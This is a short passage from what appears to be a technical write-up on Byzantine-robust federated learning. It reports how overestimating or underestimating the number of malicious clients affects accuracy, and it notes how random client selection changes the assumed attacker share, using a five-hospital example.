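With four attackers, runs that underestimated their number by one lost 43 to 50 points, while runs that overestimated it by three lost 2 to 11. An operator whose clients hold similar data can therefore guess high without losing much. When the clients' data differed greatly, a guess of seven lost 22 points even with no attackers. The attackers sent random vectors, which is a simple attack. An attack that stayed within the spread of the honest clients' vectors would probably have done less damage at the low guesses.

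When the server selects clients at random, the assumed share of attackers must also allow for rounds that happen to include more attackers than usual. A 2024 proof by Allouah and colleagues for this setting requires the assumed share to be higher than the true share. In a group of five hospitals with one Byzantine member, the only safe guesses for the number of attackers are 1 and 2, and choosing 2 triples the lower bound on κ from 1/3 to 1.
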